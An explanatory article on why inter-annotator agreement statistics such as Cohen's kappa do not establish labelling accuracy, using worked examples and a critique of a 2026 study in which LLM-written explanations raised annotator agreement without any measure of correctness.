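# Do LLM explanations make annotators more correct, or only more alike? Agreement and accuracy in labelling studies

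## What is the difference between annotators agreeing and annotators being right?

Annotators label data by assigning categories to items such as sentences, posts or images. Researchers use these labels to measure something in a body of text, or to train and test machine-learning models. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write reasons for or against a label, and some projects show these explanations to their annotators. Annotators who read the same explanation often agree with each other more, but whether they are also right more often has to be measured separately.

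Suppose two annotators must label the sentiment of this sentence from a product review as positive or negative: "The battery lasts all day, which is lucky, because the charger broke within a week." One thinks of the battery and picks positive, while the other thinks of the charger and picks negative. If both had thought of the battery, they would have agreed, but nobody could tell from their agreement alone whether positive was the right label.

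To tell whether annotators are right, a study needs a gold standard, meaning reference labels that count as correct. For a sentence from a review, the gold label might come from the reviewer's star rating. If the reviewer gave one star, the gold label is negative, and two annotators who agree on positive are both wrong. A star rating is a fact that anyone can look up. Other studies ask experts to settle each label, which is called adjudication, or take the majority vote of several annotators.

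An annotator's accuracy, or correctness, is the share of her labels that match the gold standard. Inter-annotator agreement compares annotators' labels only with each other, so it needs no gold standard, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey from 2008, work through a small case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information:

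| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 statements and 50 requests out of 100 utterances, so observed agreement (Po) is 70/100 = 0.70. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Two people choosing labels at random with equal probability would agree on half the items if there were two labels, and on a third if there were three. Percent agreement is therefore hard to compare across tasks.

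Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement to expect by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

"Chance" has a particular meaning in this formula. Each annotator keeps her overall habits but applies them without looking at the item. Annotator A calls 30% of the utterances statements and B calls 40% of them statements, so by chance both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items. Both would say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Added up, Pe is 0.54, and

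κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35.

The two annotators achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting the agreeing pairs on each item and estimating chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. Krippendorff's alpha also takes any number of annotators, copes with missing labels, and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a far one. Taking order into account can change the result a good deal. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) give an example in which five people rated how strong a political challenger looked in each of 40 newspaper articles, on a scale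 from 0 to 3. Alpha is 0.76 if the ratings are treated as ordered and 0.48 if they are treated as unrelated categories.

Hayes and Krippendorff oppose any use of Cohen's kappa to measure reliability. Its chance baseline drops when two annotators favour different labels, so a systematic difference between them can raise the coefficient. The objection is sound, but the effect is usually small. For the table above, kappa is 0.348, while a coefficient with a pooled baseline is 0.341.

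### Reliable labels and valid labels

Content analysts, who code texts for social research, have long distinguished between the reliability and the validity of labels. Labels are reliable if other annotators, working separately from the same instructions, would produce the same ones. They are valid if they capture the truth about the items. Agreement is evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. But reliable labels can still be invalid. Two observers of an event, they write, "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

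The distinction is easy to lose when the gold standard comes from the very annotators under test. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models understand indirect speech such as sarcasm, reports a human "accuracy" of 61%, with the annotators' own majority vote as the reference. Three annotators labelled each of 300 scenarios. All three agreed on 43 scenarios and two of the three on another 163, which leaves 94 on which each chose a different label. Count three matches for every unanimous scenario, two for every majority and one for every three-way split, and the total is 549 out of 900, or 61%. The figure follows from the pattern of votes alone. It would be the same if the majority had misread every scenario. (The benchmark puts "accuracy" in quotation marks, and such utterances may well have more than one valid reading.)

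### The limit that disagreement sets

Agreement does constrain correctness, from one side. When two annotators give an item different labels, at most one of the labels matches the gold standard, so the pair scores at most one out of two on that item. On an item where they agree, the pair can score two out of two. If they disagree on a share D of the items, their mean accuracy is therefore at most

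(1 − D) × 1 + D × ½ = 1 − D/2.

The annotators in the table disagree on 30 utterances in 100, so their average accuracy can be at most 85%. For a larger group, the limit is 100% minus half the average disagreement over all pairs. Researchers can calculate this limit without a gold standard. If the annotators in a study disagree on 40% of items, for example, their average accuracy is at most 80%.

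Nothing comparable holds from below. With only two labels to choose from, exactly one annotator is right on each item where they disagree, and mean accuracy is

D/2 + (1 − D) × q,

where q is the share of the agreed items on which the common label is correct. Agreement statistics contain no information about q. In the table it could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the annotators' mean accuracy anywhere between 15% and 85%. Now suppose that they talk the utterances over until they agree on all 100. D falls to zero, mean accuracy equals q, and the possible range runs from 0% to 100%. Greater agreement raises the ceiling and lowers the floor. With three or more labels, both annotators can be wrong even where they disagree, and the floor is zero from the start.

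### Why a high kappa looks like quality

Researchers nonetheless tend to treat high agreement as proof of a dataset's quality. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about relationships between people, reports an alpha of 0.8125, above the common threshold of 0.80, and concludes from this that the dataset is reliable for analysis and for training models. *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of sentences from US court decisions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between human annotators and a language model's labels, and presents it as validation of both the guidelines and the model. But kappa would also rise if a person and the model misread the same legal phrasing in the same way.

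The agreement thresholds are conventions. A kappa of 0.85 is "almost perfect" on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 go back to Krippendorff, who later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". They also cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients poorly predicted how well a model could learn from the labels. Random disagreement did little harm, but disagreement with a regular pattern did a lot, even when kappa was high. A good alpha is therefore weaker evidence of good training data than *PIVOTSBench* suggests.

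Still, there is a respectable argument behind the habit. Suppose that two labels are equally common, that both annotators are right with the same probability p on either kind of item, and that the mistakes of one have nothing to do with the mistakes of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Each uses each label half the time, so Pe is ½. Then

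κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)².

Solving this for p gives each annotator's accuracy: p = (1 + √κ) / 2. In a 2026 experiment with model-written explanations, kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98, which by this formula implies that each annotator's accuracy rose from about 94% to about 99.5%. This fits the ordinary intuition that when people who work separately keep giving the same answer, the obvious explanation is that the answer is right.

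The next table compares this estimate with the limits that hold however the annotators' errors are related. All rows are for the case where there are two labels and each annotator uses both equally often.

| Kappa | Percent agreement | Lowest possible mean accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent | Highest possible mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | 15% | 81.6% | 85% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 10% | 88.7% | 90% |
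| 0.76 | 88% | 6% | 93.6% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 2.5% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

When kappa is high, the accuracy estimated from it is close to the highest that the agreement allows. For example, reading a kappa of 0.76 as "94% correct" assumes almost the best possible accuracy for that level of agreement.

The equation also has a second solution, p = (1 − √κ) / 2, so two annotators who were each wrong 94% of the time would also reach κ = 0.76. Researchers rightly dismiss this solution for ordinary sentences, but they do so because they already believe that annotators do better than a coin toss, not because the labels rule it out.

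Bakeman's *KappaAcc* (2022) describes a program, based on a model that Gardner published in 1995, that finds how accurate simulated annotators would need to be to produce the kappa that real ones obtained. In Bakeman's example, two annotators make 120 judgments with five labels and reach a kappa of 0.61. Simulated annotators would need to be 82% accurate to reach the same kappa. He wants researchers to ask whether annotators are accurate enough instead of whether kappa is big enough.

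One of his reasons is that kappa depends on the number of labels. For K equally common labels, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the formula becomes κ = ((Kp − 1) / (K − 1))². Annotators who are right 85% of the time (p = 0.85) then reach 0.49 with two labels and 0.69 with ten. On the Landis and Koch scale, their agreement would be "moderate" with two labels and "substantial" with ten.

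Bakeman acknowledges that the result is an inference from an ideal world, since computing real accuracy requires knowing the true labels. He also lists the conditions for this inference, including that annotators work without knowing each other's choices.

### What a common explanation does to the argument

A shared explanation breaks this assumption of independence. Two annotators who never see each other's labels can still make mistakes that have a common source if both have read the same model-written case for "positive".

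A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let c be the amount by which the probability that both annotators are right exceeds p² (in statistical terms, the covariance of their correctness). The probability that both are wrong then exceeds (1 − p)² by the same amount, and

κ = (2p − 1)² + 4c.

Kappa can rise because annotators become more accurate, which raises p, or because they make the same mistakes more often, which raises c. If two independent annotators are each right 93.6% of the time, they make the same mistake on about 0.4% of items, and kappa is 0.76. If their accuracy stays the same but they make the same mistake on 5.9% of items, kappa rises to 0.98.

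Artstein and Poesio illustrate why the source of agreement matters with an investor who consults two analysts, one habitually optimistic and the other habitually pessimistic. The analysts will seldom agree, but when both recommend buying a share, the investor has more reason for confidence than if two like-minded analysts had given the same advice.

Krippendorff's rules for measuring reliability, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require annotators to work independently. Labels that annotators reach after discussing their judgments or consulting each other on hard cases cannot be used to measure reliability.

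A model's explanation seems closer to a consultation of this kind than to written guidelines, which annotators always share and nobody objects to. Hayes and Krippendorff even require common instructions. Guidelines state a general rule, which each annotator must apply to the item herself. An explanation gives reasons about the particular item, so it does part of the work that the second annotator was there to repeat. Agreement among people who have all read it may still show that the whole procedure, explanation included, gives repeatable results, but it is much weaker evidence that each of them would have found the answer without it.

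### When one label is common

Kappa also changes with how common each label is (its prevalence), even when annotators are equally accurate. If 95% of utterances are statements, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Two independent annotators who are right 94% of the time on items of either class have a kappa of 0.77 on balanced data, but 0.39 if 95% of the items belong to one class. A difference in kappa between two rounds of labelling may therefore come partly from a change in the mix of labels.

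*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. A language model labelled the reasoning steps of AI research agents, and three experts checked its labels on a sample of 25 traces, the records of an agent's work. The experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was 0.067 because nearly every verdict was "correct" and they would have agreed almost as often by chance. One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels and had a kappa of −0.006. Those figures are consistent with both experts accepting 410 labels, only one expert rejecting two others, and only the other rejecting the remaining three.

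Such cases are common enough to have a name, the kappa paradox. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers checking answers for hallucinations (statements a model has made up) gave the same verdict on 74% of them, yet Fleiss' kappa was negative.

Researchers usually respond by switching to another coefficient. Ríos-García and colleagues report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853. With two labels, PABAK sets Pe at one half regardless of the data, so it equals 2Po − 1. This only rescales percent agreement, so it adds no information beyond the 92.6%. Hayes and Krippendorff criticise this kind of correction because rarely used categories inflate it, and one of the two labels here is rarely used.

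Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, chose Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient whose chance baseline does not rise when one label dominates. In their study, scientists judged individual criticisms from peer reviews of published papers. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. They agreed on whether the evidence for it was sufficient 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 ("slight" agreement) and an AC1 of 0.86 ("almost perfect").

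*PIVOTSBench* cites an overall alpha above 0.80 as evidence that its dataset is reliable. For one rating dimension, alpha is lower because more than 70% of the samples fall into the neutral category, so the paper cites exact agreement of 86.23% instead. This change of measure is somewhat convenient, and a reader may fairly ask what result would have counted as evidence against the labels.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. When one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of items given that label by one annotator that the other annotator also gives it. People who approve everything without looking can produce high agreement on the common label, so a test of whether annotators can tell the labels apart has to depend on the rare one. On this view, the value of 0.067 is informative because it means that when one expert objected to one of the model's labels, another expert seldom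 objected to the same label.

The labels may still have been good. Artstein and Poesio calculate that random labelling at 95 to 5 would be right on at least 85.7% of items, because most items belong to the common class. So kappa can be near zero even when nearly all the labels are correct, and a kappa near one doesn't rule out that nearly all of them are wrong. For the experts who checked the model, 92.6% agreement doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong label. To test that, someone would have to give them labels already known to be wrong and count how many they reject.

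## What happened in the experiment that raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.98?

Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 in an experiment at the University of Minnesota. In *ReasonScaffold*, Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) studied how annotators respond to a language model's reasons when they never see the label the model would choose. Many annotation tools suggest a label, and annotators may simply accept it. The procedure, also called ReasonScaffold, is meant to help annotators with the model's reasons without suggesting a label.

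### The two passes

Annotators labelled 500 utterances from conversations in two tasks. In one, they labelled the sentiment of each utterance as positive, negative or neutral. In the other, they decided whether it expressed an opinion, meaning a personal evaluation, judgement, preference or stance. Each task had four annotators, all fluent in English and with labelling experience. They received the same definitions and examples but no joint training, because the researchers wanted to see how much their labels would differ without it.

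In the first pass, the annotators labelled every utterance alone, without any model output. They did not know a second pass would follow, so they had no reason to leave hard cases for later.

The model then wrote a two-part explanation for each utterance. The first part gave invented, typical examples of each label, which showed how the model distinguished between labels such as neutral and negative. The second analysed the utterance step by step and identified cues such as hedges, intensifiers and indirect complaints.

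In the second pass, the annotators reviewed their labels alongside these explanations. The researchers presented the explanations as arguments that might be wrong, and told annotators to change a label only if the explanation revealed a cue they had missed or clarified the boundary between two labels.

| Task | Kappa, first pass | Kappa, second pass | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
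| Opinion detection | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

The first-pass kappa of 0.76 was ordinary. *Sentiment Analysis for Open Domain Conversational Agent* (2021) reports a similar kappa, 0.764, for people who used a five-point scale to label what users said to a chatbot, without help from a model. A kappa of 0.98 is unusually high, and Sudheendra and Srivastava advise caution about it because the dataset was small and the setting controlled.

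The last column is the revision rate, the number of revised labels divided by the total number of labels. Sudheendra and Srivastava call it the Annotator Effort Proxy, though they warn that it does not measure effort or time. An annotator who carefully reads 500 explanations and changes nothing scores zero. Sudheendra and Srivastava still infer from the low rate that a second pass would take only modest extra time. This doesn't follow, because reading is most of the work.

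The researchers conclude from the large rise in kappa and the small number of revisions that the explanations clarified a few ambiguous utterances and didn't affect the rest. In the review sentence about the battery and the charger, for example, an annotator who had thought only of the battery might change her label after reading an explanation that mentioned the charger. But an explanation that focused on the battery could just as easily lead two annotators to agree on "positive".

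The experiment cannot show whether the explanations made annotators more correct or only more alike, because Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure correctness. They studied what they call interpretive alignment, or whether annotators read the utterances in the same way. In the first version of the paper, *Evaluating Reasoning-Based Scaffolds for Human-AI Co-Annotation* (2026), they described a study of annotators' behaviour "rather than a full evaluation of annotation accuracy". The later version drops "full", which is more accurate. They add that the explanations may have introduced shared biases, and that future work should use gold labels or expert adjudication "to distinguish improved understanding from correlated error".

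Elsewhere, the paper claims more than this caveat allows. It says the safeguards in its design ensure that changes "reflect interpretive clarification rather than assimilation to model outputs", but the experiment measured nothing that could distinguish the two.

### The debt to the Delphi method

Sudheendra and Srivastava modelled the two passes on the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s to collect expert opinion. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, then reconsider after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. After some rounds, the organisers combine the final answers statistically. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, notes that the resulting consensus often substitutes for empirical evidence where none exists.

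Showing people each other's answers can be expected to produce consensus, so the researchers at RAND tested whether the consensus was also right. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments in which students answered questions to which only the experimenters knew the answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, each student saw the group's median answer and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

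The answers became more alike, and more often than not the median also moved closer to the truth. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions. After a round of feedback, the median was more accurate on eight questions, unchanged on eight and less accurate on four. Without the true answers, the four changes for the worse would also have looked like progress. Dalkey considers the gain in accuracy the most significant result and warns that convergence is undesirable if it leads away from the correct answer.

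Dalkey also tested the common belief that a group whose members agree is more likely to be right. On average, the group's error was larger when the first-round answers to a question were more spread out, though for single questions the correlation was only 0.26. People gave these answers separately, but the answers still contained more error than random scatter around the truth would produce, which Dalkey attributes to bias. Still, agreement in the first round was some evidence of accuracy. The smaller spread in later rounds is weaker evidence, because the feedback itself pulled the answers together. Likewise, the kappa of 0.98 in ReasonScaffold is weaker evidence of accuracy than the 0.76, because it comes from people who had all read the same explanations rather than from people who had worked separately.

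Later Delphi researchers still tested for accuracy. Sudheendra and Srivastava cite a 1975 handbook as their source for the method. In one chapter, *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff defines improvement as an increase in accuracy. He measures a group's error as how far its answer is from the verified answer, as a proportion of the verified answer.

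Sentiment is partly a matter of judgement, unlike the answers to almanac questions, but people converge on both. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, found that groups converged about as much on value judgements as on factual ones. They took this as support for using Delphi on questions of value. It also means that convergence is not evidence that a question has a factual answer.

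ReasonScaffold differs from Delphi in the source of the feedback. A Delphi summary combines many people's separate answers, so one person's mistake has little effect on the median. In ReasonScaffold, all annotators read the same text from one model, with no other answers to offset its mistakes.

The closest precedent at RAND is an experiment by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, which gave participants a relevant fact along with the usual summary. Accuracy rose significantly, and participants changed more of their answers. This gives some support to the idea that information about an item helps people judge it. But these participants received facts, whereas a model's explanation can be wrong. Sudheendra and Srivastava judged the quality of the explanations only indirectly, from how annotators responded to them.

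### Did the annotators follow the model?

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen earlier. Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge they did not measure it directly, but they give several reasons to think it played little part. Annotators never saw the model's label. They revised few labels, and the revisions went in both directions. Kappa compares annotators with each other, so a rise in kappa need not mean that annotators followed the model.

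Withholding the label probably helps, but an explanation can still reveal it. For example, if an explanation of the invented utterance "Well, at least it turned on this time" points to the grudging "at least" and the implied earlier failures, few readers will doubt that the model's label is negative. The researchers do not report whether people could guess the labels from the explanations.

The argument from direction assumes that anchoring would shift labels towards one answer, as it would if the model favoured "negative" for nearly everything. But if the model labels some utterances positive and others negative, annotators who follow it will make changes in both directions. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare each revised label with the model's label for the same utterance. They do not report this comparison, although they had the model's label probabilities and used them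 for a different check.

They are right that kappa between annotators does not measure agreement with the model, but that also means it cannot rule out that the annotators adopted the model's reading.

The low revision rate is also weak evidence. The instructions discouraged changes, and the rate averages all labels, including those on the many utterances nobody disputed. Anchoring would matter most on the disputed utterances. Sudheendra and Srivastava write that a substantial portion of these reached agreement, but do not give the number.

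The kappas allow an estimate. Disagreement equals (1 − κ)(1 − Pe), where Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If Pe stays about the same, the net share of disagreement that disappeared is

(0.98 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 92%

for sentiment, and about 44% for opinion detection. So after reading the same explanations, annotators who had disagreed about sentiment nearly always ended up with the same label. This could happen because the explanations were very good, or because annotators deferred to them whenever they were in doubt.

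The explanations probably caused most of the change. Some of it might have happened without them, since people catch slips when they look at their work again, but the experiment does not show how much because no group relabelled the utterances without explanations. A second look alone seems unlikely to remove eleven disagreements out of twelve, because it gives two people who read an utterance differently no particular reason to settle on the same reading.

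### Checks on the model

Sudheendra and Srivastava also tested the model's consistency by running it three times on the same 100 utterances, at a setting that leaves little randomness in the output. Its label probabilities had a mean correlation of 0.94 between runs. This is evidence that the probabilities are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Annotators saw only the model's explanations, and the test didn't check whether those were consistent.

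The researchers also checked the model's probabilities against what they call human consensus, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the actual outcomes, so a perfect score is 0. The model scored 0.09 for sentiment and 0.12 for opinion detection, and they conclude that its probabilities are well calibrated.

The paper does not specify which pass supplied the consensus labels. If they came from the first pass, this is a fair comparison between the model and people who had not seen its output. Labels from the second pass came from people who had just read the model's reasoning, so a good score might partly reflect its influence. Scoring the model against both sets would have shown whether the labels moved closer to its probabilities between passes, which would be direct evidence that annotators had moved towards the model.

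### The revision rate looks too low

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The following calculation uses only Sudheendra and Srivastava's kappas and revision rates, though they do not make it themselves.

Suppose that Pe is 0.4 for a pair of annotators, a reasonable value for three labels in moderately uneven use. With a kappa of 0.76, they disagree on 0.24 × 0.6 = 14.4% of the utterances, or 72 of 500. With a kappa of 0.98, they disagree on 1.2%, or 6 utterances. Removing each of the other 66 disagreements requires at least one changed label, so the pair must have revised at least 6.6% of their 1,000 labels. The reported revision rate is 0.74%, or about seven labels.

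In general, if Pe hardly changes,

revision rate ≥ ½ (κ₂ − κ₁)(1 − Pe),

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the kappas before and after. The minimum is 0.11(1 − Pe) for sentiment and 0.06(1 − Pe) for opinion detection.

This minimum doesn't depend on the number of annotators, which the paper leaves unclear. Sudheendra and Srivastava describe four annotators per task, with kappa averaged over pairs, but refer to "the two annotators" when analysing disagreements. With four annotators instead of two, one revision can remove up to three disagreements instead of one, but there are also six pairs to average over instead of one and twice as many labels, so these effects cancel out.

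The next table shows what the reported rates would require. The last two rows assume that annotators use the labels in similar proportions.

| | Sentiment | Opinion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reported revision rate | 0.74% | 1.05% |
| Minimum rate if all labels are equally common | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Pe needed for the reported rate to be possible | about 0.93 | about 0.83 |
| Share of utterances with the most common label at that Pe | about 96.5% | about 90% |
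| Utterances on which a pair first disagreed at that Pe | about 8 of 500 | about 24 of 500 |

Such a small number of revisions can change Pe only slightly. Even if every revision changed it in the most favourable direction, the required values would still be about 0.93 and 0.80.

One innocent explanation is that the classes really were that skewed. This is possible, since much of ordinary conversation is neutral. Sudheendra and Srivastava do not report how often each label occurred, and neither does the abstract of the first version. But if nearly all the utterances were neutral, annotators agreed on more than 98% of them from the start, and the whole rise from 0.76 to 0.98 came from about seven utterances. That would be odd for a task the researchers chose because people tend to disagree on it.

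Such a skew would also make the model's Brier score of 0.09 look poor. If 96.5% of the utterances had the same label, a forecaster who ignored the utterances and always gave each label a probability equal to its overall share would score 0.07 or lower, which is better than the model's score.

Another possibility is that the researchers divided by something other than the number of labels in one pass. If they counted the labels from both passes, the real revision rate for sentiment would be 1.48%, which would still require about 93% of the utterances to have the same label. The 0.74% figure is weak evidence that they used a different denominator. Four annotators who label 500 utterances produce 2,000 labels, and no whole number of revisions comes to 0.74% of 2,000, or of 1,000, although 1.05% of 2,000 is exactly 21.

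Some sentiment labels may have been missing, which can affect kappa. In *Sentiment Analysis for Open Domain Conversational Agent*, kappa is 0.764 without the utterances that one annotator skipped and 0.70 with them. But a few missing labels could not account for a revision rate that is about nine times too low at a Pe of 0.4. That would take a larger mismatch, for example if the researchers calculated kappa on a small, contentious part of the data and the revision rate on all of it.

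A misplaced decimal point would also reconcile the sentiment figures. A revision rate of 7.4% would just exceed the 7.3% minimum for three equally common labels. This is only a guess, and the paper gives the revision rates as below 1.1% in several places. If it were correct, annotators would have changed about one sentiment label in fourteen, which is more than the "minimal revision" that the abstract describes.

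## How can agreement rise while correctness does not?

Suppose two annotators label 500 sentences as positive or negative, with 250 in each class. Working alone, both are right on 410 sentences, both are wrong on 30, and they disagree on 60. They agree on 440 sentences, or 88%. If each uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76, the same as in the first pass of the Minnesota sentiment task. Exactly one annotator is right on each disputed sentence, so 410 × 2 + 60 = 880 of their 1,000 labels are correct, and mean accuracy happens to be 88% too.

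The annotators then read a model's explanations. On 54 of the 60 disputed sentences, one of them changes her label to match the other's. They now agree on 494 sentences, and kappa is 0.976 if the labels stay balanced. Their accuracy depends on how often the annotator who changed her label had been wrong.

| | Kappa | Both right | Both wrong | Still disputed | Mean accuracy | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
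|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanations | 0.76 | 410 | 30 | 60 | 88.0% | 6.8% |
| 40 of 54 settled correctly | 0.976 | 450 | 44 | 6 | 90.6% | 8.9% |
| 27 of 54 settled correctly | 0.976 | 437 | 57 | 6 | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| 14 of 54 settled correctly | 0.976 | 424 | 70 | 6 | 85.4% | 14.2% |

The annotators could have reached the middle result without any explanations. If they had settled each of the 54 sentences by tossing a coin, they would have got about 27 right, and kappa would have risen just as much.

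Even when they settle 40 correctly, the number of shared errors rises from 30 to 44. This matters if the project sends disputed sentences to an expert. Suppose that the expert is always right. Without explanations, she corrects all 60 disputed sentences and the finished dataset is 94% correct. With them, she sees only six, and the dataset is 91.2% correct. The explanations have made the annotators more accurate and the dataset less accurate, because 14 mistakes that the expert would have caught no longer reach her. (They have also saved her 54 decisions, which may be worth it.)

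### The break-even point

Each disputed sentence starts with one correct label out of two. Settling it correctly adds a correct label, and settling it wrongly removes one. Let s be the share of all items that the annotators settle, and let q now be the share of those items that they settle correctly. Then

change in mean accuracy = s × [q × ½ − (1 − q) × ½] = s(q − ½).

In the example, s is 54/500 = 0.108. With 40 of the 54 settled correctly, q is 0.74 and accuracy rises by 2.6 percentage points. The rise in kappa is s / (1 − Pe) = 0.216, which does not depend on q. It therefore shows that accuracy changed by at most 5.4 points, but not whether it rose or fell.

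With three or more labels, two annotators can disagree and both be wrong, so their average accuracy on disputed items may start below ½. That starting accuracy then replaces the ½ in the formula. For example, if neither annotator is right on a fifth of the disputed items, their starting accuracy is 0.4, and they become more accurate if they settle more than 40% of all disputed items correctly.

The break-even point applies only to the disputed items, so a model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether following it helps. A model that is right on 430 of the 440 undisputed sentences and 20 of the 60 disputed ones would be 90% accurate, compared with 88% for the annotators. But if the annotators followed it on 54 of the disputed sentences and it was right on a third of those, their accuracy would fall to 86.2%.

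### Changes that leave kappa the same

Annotators may also change labels on which they already agreed. Suppose misleading explanations lead both annotators to switch from the right label to the same wrong one on 20 sentences, ten from each class. They agree as often as before, so kappa stays at 0.976, but accuracy drops by four points. In the best case in the table, accuracy drops from 90.6% to 86.6%, which is below the annotators' starting accuracy.

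The full rule therefore has two more terms:

change in mean accuracy = s(q − ½) + g − h,

where g is the share of items on which both annotators move from wrong to right, and h the share on which both move from right to wrong. (This assumes that the explanations create no new disagreements.)

Annotators probably change undisputed labels less readily, since many of these sentences are easy, but there are far more undisputed labels than disputed ones. In the example, the 20 sentences are only 5% of those that both annotators had labelled correctly.

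These changes do show up in the revision rate, which rises from 5.4% to 9.4%. Accuracy cannot change by more than the share of labels that were revised. If the 0.74% revision rate that Sudheendra and Srivastava report for sentiment is right, their explanations changed accuracy by at most 0.74 percentage points either way, but if the true rate was 7.4%, the limit is 7.4 points.

### Four ways to converge

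An explanation can increase agreement by directing annotators to the same cue, such as the battery or the charger in the review sentence. This should improve accuracy when an annotator has missed a detail that decides the label, such as a "not" in a long sentence, because she can then check it herself. It is less likely to improve accuracy when a sentence contains cues for both labels and the explanation emphasizes one of them.

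Annotators may also infer the model's label and adopt it, even if the explanation never states it. In that case, q is the model's accuracy on the sentences where they do so. With two labels, this helps if the model is right on more than half of those sentences.

Other disagreements are about where one category ends and the next begins. Two people can read "The parcel came on Tuesday, as promised" the same way, and one may call it neutral and the other positive. The explanations in ReasonScaffold began with typical examples of each label, which could have given annotators a common boundary. This helps if the boundary matches the gold standard, but otherwise the annotators will mislabel a whole group of similar sentences. Suppose that 30 of the 54 settled sentences depend on one boundary and the annotators settle half of the other 24 correctly. Accuracy then ends at 91% if the boundary is right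 and 85% if it is wrong. Researchers who know where the boundary should be can put it in the guidelines without using a model.

Finally, an explanation may persuade annotators because it is well written. Language models can write fluently in support of a wrong label, so fluency helps annotators judge a label only if a model's explanations become noticeably vaguer or clumsier when the model is wrong. Otherwise, fluency mainly makes annotators more willing to follow the model, including on sentences they had labelled correctly. Experiments with explanations known to be wrong could measure how often this happens.

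One explanation can work in several of these ways. In each case, accuracy improves if annotators who are wrong change their labels more often than annotators who are right.

### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied a similar problem with numerical estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, gave five estimates per question and earned money for estimates close to the truth. They learned nothing about the others' answers on a third of the questions, saw the group's average after each round on another third, and saw everyone's estimates on the rest.

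Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers much more alike. The group's combined estimate became only slightly more accurate, a change that Lorenz and colleagues did not consider significant. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, and the students became more confident than those who had worked alone.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, challenged this conclusion by looking at the students' earnings, which depended on their individual accuracy. The exchange of information had made individuals more accurate. In their response, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals could improve but argued that the group had not. Both can be true because of an identity for squared errors:

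error of the group's mean = average individual error − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 200 and two people guess 100 and 220. The average of their individual squared errors is 5,200, while their mean guess of 160 has a squared error of 1,600. If both people change their guess to 160, their average individual squared error falls to 1,600, but the squared error of their mean guess is still 1,600.

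In labelling, Farrell's measure corresponds to the accuracy of the annotators, and the measure used by Lorenz and colleagues corresponds to the accuracy of the combined label. But the gain for individuals does not carry over to labelling. People who converge on the mean of their estimates always reduce their average squared error, but annotators cannot do the same because there is no label halfway between "positive" and "negative". If two annotators settle a disagreement by picking one of their labels at random, they are, on average, no more accurate than before.

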